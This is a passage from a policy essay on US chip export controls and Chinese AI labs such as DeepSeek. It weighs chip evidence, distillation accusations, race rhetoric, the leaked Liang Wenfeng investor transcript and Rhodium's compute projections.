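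DeepSeek therefore almost certainly had access to Blackwells and probably trained V4 on them. Nobody has shown that the chips were in Inner Mongolia or that DeepSeek broke the law. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in other countries over the internet, which would leave the same fingerprint as using chips in Inner Mongolia. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), pointed out that the controls restrict "where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", so a data centre in Malaysia can comply fully while a customer in Shenzhen uses its chips.

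### Companies or a national team

Based on its discovery, Anthropic argued that much of the Chinese labs' quick progress came from American models, and that people were wrong to take that progress as a sign that export controls were useless. It said some of the labs were "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", and warned that authoritarian governments could use distilled models for hacking, disinformation and surveillance.

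Interconnected, a blog on technology and business, offered a commercial explanation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are independent labs that struggle to find good training data, and Interconnected argued that this mattered more than their nationality. That would explain why Anthropic did not name China's large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. The explanation became less convincing in September, when US agencies accused Alibaba too.

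The chip evidence also differs between labs. The newest models DePue could analyze from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched the older Hopper chips, and the four labs with Blackwells switched to them at different times over about six months. This looks more like companies finding their own chips than the government distributing them, though it is weak evidence of how Beijing behaves.

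Independent companies still have to obey the state. In the January 2025 exchange with Simeon, Teortaxes guessed that this meant little more than applying a filter. The written rules require more. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and a 2024 technical standard requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for harmless ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was building censorship into the model itself, not just adding a filter. This doesn't show that the rules delay releases, as Simeon claimed they do, but it counts against the idea that they are a formality.

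The most serious claim about DeepSeek came from a senior State Department official, who told Reuters in 2025 that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations. If that is true, DeepSeek's commercial motives are little reassurance, and the hawks are right about the lab Teortaxes most admires. Even so, calling the Chinese labs a national team lumps together companies that took very different amounts of data from Claude and used different chips.

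### Does talk of a race produce hawkish policy?

In a February 2026 post on state policy, Teortaxes used the phrase "unaligned utilitarians". Utilitarians judge actions by the total good they do, and AI researchers call a system unaligned when it pursues the wrong goals. The phrase is a jibe at somebody's values, not evidence that they caused any particular law. Techdirt's Mike Masnick made the causal claim more directly in July 2026. He attributed talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open-weight models to "oh no China" propaganda, and compared it to the campaign against TikTok.

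The chip controls are older than most of the talk about racing to AGI. The first rule, justified mainly on military grounds, came out nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT. But three weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had already argued that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

The clearest case of a hawkish measure promoted in race language is a bill that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced on 29 January 2025. It would have banned imports and exports of AI technology between the US and China, American investment in Chinese AI, and joint research. Read literally, it would have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Hawley called China "our greatest adversary" and said that American economic superiority required cutting China off from American ingenuity. Amodei's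 essay appeared on the same day, so it can't have inspired the bill. Both were more likely reactions to DeepSeek's sudden fame and the stock market crash two days earlier. The bill did not become law, and by the end of the year President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

The US administration also held back some restrictions for diplomatic reasons. During 2025, a committee of several US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported that the administration then declined to publish the listings because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. By June 2026, it had added nobody to the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade. The Reuters story in Malay Mail (2026) reported that some of the companies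 approved for listing had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. The administration's decision not to list even these companies suggests that fear of China alone does not drive policy.

Business interests can have the same effect. In July, Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models, and most of the AI industry signed it. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. The letter was about open weights and American AI leadership, so its signatories were using the language of competition to argue against a restriction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had similarly argued that selling chips to China would discourage Huawei from catching up.

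On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Anthropic had used the same phrase in February, which suggests that its account had some influence, though the agencies may have had their own evidence. The advisory was a warning and imposed no restrictions. In November, Reuters reported that, according to one US official, Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official was thinking in terms of a race, in which the size of the gap matters most.

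In October, Beijing proposed its own export controls on AI technology. People who fear that each side's restrictions will provoke more from the other would expect this, and there is a precedent. In August 2020, three weeks after Trump ordered a ban on dealings with TikTok's owner, China restricted exports of the recommendation algorithms that such apps depend on. But a month is little time to draft such rules in response to an advisory, and a government may want to keep its best technology at home whatever its rival does.

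The administration resumed adding companies to the Entity List in November, for a narrower reason. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the administration listed seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names all seven, which include a subsidiary of Alibaba but not DeepSeek. The stated reason concerns the enforcement of existing rules, with no mention of a race.

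Dates and official reasons can't settle whether race talk causes such measures, partly because officials may give a military reason for something they want for competitive reasons. DeepSeek's success could also plausibly have caused both, since it alarmed people who talk about a race and gave legislators something to act on. Better evidence would be a record of officials who opposed a restriction, heard the race argument and changed their minds, and the committee's files on DeepSeek would also help. Its members could have approved the listing because of the company's alleged work for the Chinese military, without believing in a race at all. The critics would have a much stronger case if the files showed that members were mainly worried about how good DeepSeek's models had become.

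## What DeepSeek's founder said about the controls, and whether they work

In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained to investors why Chinese models were not better, at a time when officials in Washington were worried about how good they had become. He spoke for about four hours at an online meeting, when DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time. The transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), and both supporters and critics of the chip controls could find support for their views in it.

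Liang has not confirmed the text, and some passages are garbled. The best reason to think it broadly genuine is that DeepSeek reacted within days by telling prospective investors it was suspending its second funding round, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

### What Liang told investors

In *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang quotes Liang as saying, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources." Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalents", presumably Nvidia H100s, and said most of the chips had arrived in the past month or two. By his account, the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters to produce each word, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. Training a model on the American scale would take 50,000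 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's new 950s and leave none for research, and Huawei had offered DeepSeek only 16,000 chips.

Liang estimated that four 950s match one GB300, so Huawei's offer was equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. He also thought Huawei was two years behind Nvidia. He expected Huawei's factories to fall short of demand in 2026, 2027 and 2028, but doubted they would still fall short in five years.

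DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first funding round, including 20 billion from Liang, according to Sinocism (2026), which published a translation of the remarks. Liang told the investors he would happily spend all of it on chips within six months, but could not find enough chips at a reasonable price.

Liang was already saying in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in Hashim, 2025, *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*). That was well before this funding round, in which he is asking for billions to buy chips and so has a reason to blame everything on a lack of them.

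Liang did overstate the point in May, when he told investors that computing power explained every difference between the two countries' AI. He gave other causes himself: Chinese labs have less capital than American ones, too many Chinese companies are splitting the available chips, and the labs started late on high-quality training data. In the translation published by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, he says Chinese labs had worked on such data for only about half a year, and that neither money nor chips limited how fast they could go.

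### Two readings of the same transcript

On 24 July, Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* that the remarks vindicated the policy. He wrote that Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips in 2026 and had to divide them among all of China's AI companies. He conceded that controls hasten the growth of China's own chip industry, but said even Liang thought it would take years to catch up. OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" on about eight times DeepSeek's total effective compute. Like Amodei in January 2025, Hashim argued that self-improving AI could make such a lead permanent.

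Bill Bishop, who writes Sinocism, shared this reading. Teortaxes replied on 24 July that such China specialists may "actually want to lose".

The phrase is a jibe about motives. The argument behind it is most likely that the controls weaken the US position they are supposed to protect, by forcing China to build chips it would otherwise have bought. Someone who rejects the race has little reason to care who loses it, so if this was the argument, Teortaxes was arguing from the hawks' premises.

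A passage in the transcript that Hashim did not quote supports this argument. Liang said that if DeepSeek could buy Nvidia's chips normally, Chinese replacements would have a hard time, but because it couldn't, everyone had been forced to work on them. Nvidia's great strength has been CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Liang thought this advantage was disappearing quickly, partly because AI can now write the replacement code. DeepSeek was also using TileLang, a programming language that makes it easier to move code from one maker's chips to another's but loses 1% or 2% in efficiency. Liang said Nvidia was digging its own grave, and he expected to show within a year that the software for Chinese chips was good enough.

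Liang is very well placed to know whether a shortage of chips hurts DeepSeek, but he can't tell us whether hurting DeepSeek helps the US. A tariff can ruin a foreign exporter and still leave the country that imposed it poorer. Whether the controls help the US depends on what it wants from them, how China responds, and how soon.

### The rules since January 2025

American policy has changed direction repeatedly since DeepSeek became famous. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, as Fortune (2025) reported. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies in *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of US controls, and that using them could also be a breach.

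The ban on the H20 lasted three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that it would apply for licences to sell the chip again, according to Rhodium Group. But in September Beijing ordered companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and buying the H20 and another Nvidia chip made for China, according to Datamation's *China Bans Tech Firms from Buying Nvidia Chips*. This may have been partly a bargaining move. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* noted that a flurry of Chinese announcements about doing without Nvidia had come just before a trade call between Trump and Xi Jinping.

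The US cleared ten Chinese firms to buy the much stronger H200 on 14 May 2026, five months after Trump agreed to its sale, according to a Reuters report restated in gentic.news' *US Clears Nvidia H200 Sales to 10 China Firms, Reversing Ban* (2026).

The US tightened its controls again in November 2026. Rhodium Group calls the Bureau's new rule the biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term. The rule stops Chinese AI developers from renting American computing power in data centres abroad, which had been legal. It also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

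Rhodium's paper of 2 December sets out two courses the US could now take. It could make a deal under which Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies, or it could shut down smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium estimated how many times more computing power the US would have than Chinese firms under each.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
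|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If China's chip industry grows at the same rate whatever the US does, strict enforcement leaves the US further ahead, whether that rate is fast or slow. Critics of the controls reject that assumption. If they are entirely right, and strict enforcement makes Chinese output grow fast while a deal keeps it slow, the US would be five times ahead in 2030 under either policy, and strict enforcement would only have given it a larger lead in the years before. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because Beijing has long wanted its own chips and won't stop building factories if Washington relents. Rhodium thinks the US will most likely not commit fully to either policy.

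### How much the controls slow China

The US and its suppliers are far ahead in chip production. In testimony to a Senate committee in June, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that US production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000. The US figure is 43 to 111 times Huawei's. At Liang's exchange rate, Huawei's 750,000 chips would equal about 190,000 of Nvidia's if all were 950s, slightly above the top of the estimated range.

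Yet Rhodium starts from a gap of only about six times in the computing power each side can use. The two figures measure different things, since one covers a year's production and the other covers everything in service. But American chips that Chinese firms have bought, smuggled or rented probably account for much of the difference. Liang said nearly all the machines DeepSeek was about to receive were Nvidia's.

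In testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch cited recent indictments covering billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips smuggled through Southeast Asia. Amodei had expected large-scale smuggling to be hard to hide, and prosecutors did find these shipments. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises Chinese press reports that, by June, large technology companies were increasingly buying banned B300s without middlemen.

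The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Transformer reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, to be roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, a smaller lag than the Institute had estimated the year before. Liang was gloomier, saying in a single answer that DeepSeek was anywhere from six months to two years behind and was using a twentieth of the computing power.

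Chinese labs manage this partly by using chips more efficiently. Kyle Chan, another witness at the April hearing, said they rely on "mixture of experts" designs, in which only a small part of a large model works on each word. DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed for attention, the process by which a model relates the words in a text to one another, and the Chinese lab Z.ai has adopted its method. Chan said the labs had to do this because they had fewer chips, as Brookings had suggested in January 2025. Distillation also helped some labs.

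But efficiency has not removed the shortage. DeepSeek's methods would achieve more with more chips, and Liang said he had seen no limit to the gains from making models larger. The shortage also limits how many customers a lab can serve. In July 2026 Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because demand for its Kimi K3 model exceeded its supply of chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from that summer's AI conference in Shanghai, gives a fair summary: "Compute constraints are real", but Chinese companies are adapting to them.

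A lag of four to seven months could mean that the controls barely work, or that China would have caught up without them. Nobody can tell which, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2025 and 2026 with free trade in chips. The Institute's figure may also understate the lag, which would favour the controls. It compares only models that outsiders can test, although American labs have stronger ones in internal use, and the lag appeared to be longer on extended hacking tasks, which matter most to security officials.

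Supporters of the controls had not promised much more than this. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025), Gregory Allen argued that controls could slow China but not stop it, and that the result would depend on smuggling and on how many chips Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, could make. The US has since done better at limiting their chip production than at stopping smuggling. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls. The Trump administration instead banned a chip, allowed it again and then approved a stronger one, so the past two years have not tested either proposal well.

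Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips that were smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. Critics of the controls can say they failed to prevent the model that alarmed Washington, while supporters can answer that Moonshot still needed American chips, so better enforcement would have hurt the company.

On balance, the controls slow Chinese labs. They probably set back the quality of the labs' best public models by months, and the labs' ability to sell those models widely by longer.

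### Does a slower China help the US?

The 2022 rule mainly targeted weapons and surveillance, but Liang was complaining about getting the tens of thousands of chips he would need to train the largest models. The Chinese army can download open-weight models that are only months behind the best American ones, and may need far fewer chips to run them than he would need for training. DeepSeek's difficulties are therefore weak evidence that the controls are keeping AI out of Chinese weapons.

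Liang's remarks give much stronger support to people who want to hold a lead until AI starts to improve itself. Liang expects the shortage to last through 2028. If the decisive period comes before then, as Amodei and Hashim think it may, the controls can work even if they make Huawei stronger in the 2030s. Rhodium reports that this camp also argues the US can safely slow its own most dangerous work only if China is slowed at the same time.

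According to The Low Down's translation, Liang told investors that progress towards AGI has "no critical point", although it may accelerate as AI speeds up AI research. DeepSeek is counting on that acceleration and wants its next model to be useful first of all to its own researchers. If progress is fast but gradual, with no decisive moment, a country that is behind in 2027 has more time to recover, and the chip industry it builds in the meantime matters more.

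The other aim, which Huang and David Sacks favoured, is to keep China dependent on American chips by selling them there. Liang's remark about being forced to use Chinese chips is good evidence that free sales would once have held Huawei back, but it is less clear that they still would. When Washington offered the H20 again in 2025, Beijing told its companies not to buy it, and Liang said Huawei's problem was that it couldn't make enough chips. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, more sales by Nvidia won't take many customers away from it, and a ban won't give it many more chips to sell.

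Huawei's output over the next few years will depend heavily on factories and the chipmaking machines inside them, which separate US controls restrict. Someone could therefore oppose the ban on selling chips and still support the ban on selling the machines. The argument that the controls create a competitor applies mostly to the chip ban, although people often debate the two bans as one policy.

The chip ban has a drawback that would be hard to reverse, though. Once DeepSeek and others have moved their software away from CUDA, Nvidia won't regain its old hold on them if the US relents. DeepSeek is already paying to speed up this move. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support Chinese hardware. In July, Transformer reported that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had built a one-gigawatt data centre using only Chinese chips.

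So the charge that the hawks "want to lose" is unfair to anyone who expects AGI by about 2028, because that person can accept everything Liang said about Huawei's future and still want the controls. The charge is more reasonable against someone who expects slow progress and supports the controls anyway.

### Teortaxes' record on DeepSeek's chips

Liang's figures also let us check two of the account's earlier judgements. In January 2025 Teortaxes dismissed the rumour that DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s. If most of DeepSeek's 20,000 H-equivalents arrived in the spring of 2026, it had fewer than 10,000 before then, and the rumoured figure was at least five times too high. This relies on Liang's word, but he had little reason to hide chips from people who were buying a share of them.

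In February 2026 Teortaxes also did not believe the claim that DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned Blackwells, but later evidence supports it. Unemployment Labs found traces in V4's weights that point to Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk also quotes Liang as saying that the big internet companies needed Huawei more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Liang did not say whose rules he meant, and by then Beijing was also restricting Nvidia's products.

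Teortaxes took DeepSeek's side both times, and was probably right about how many chips the company had and wrong about which kind. The jibe of 24 July depends on what the controls do to China's chip industry, which neither post forecast. Liang has promised to prove within a year, by around May 2027, that Chinese chips have good enough software, and the result will be a better test of the controls' effect than either post.
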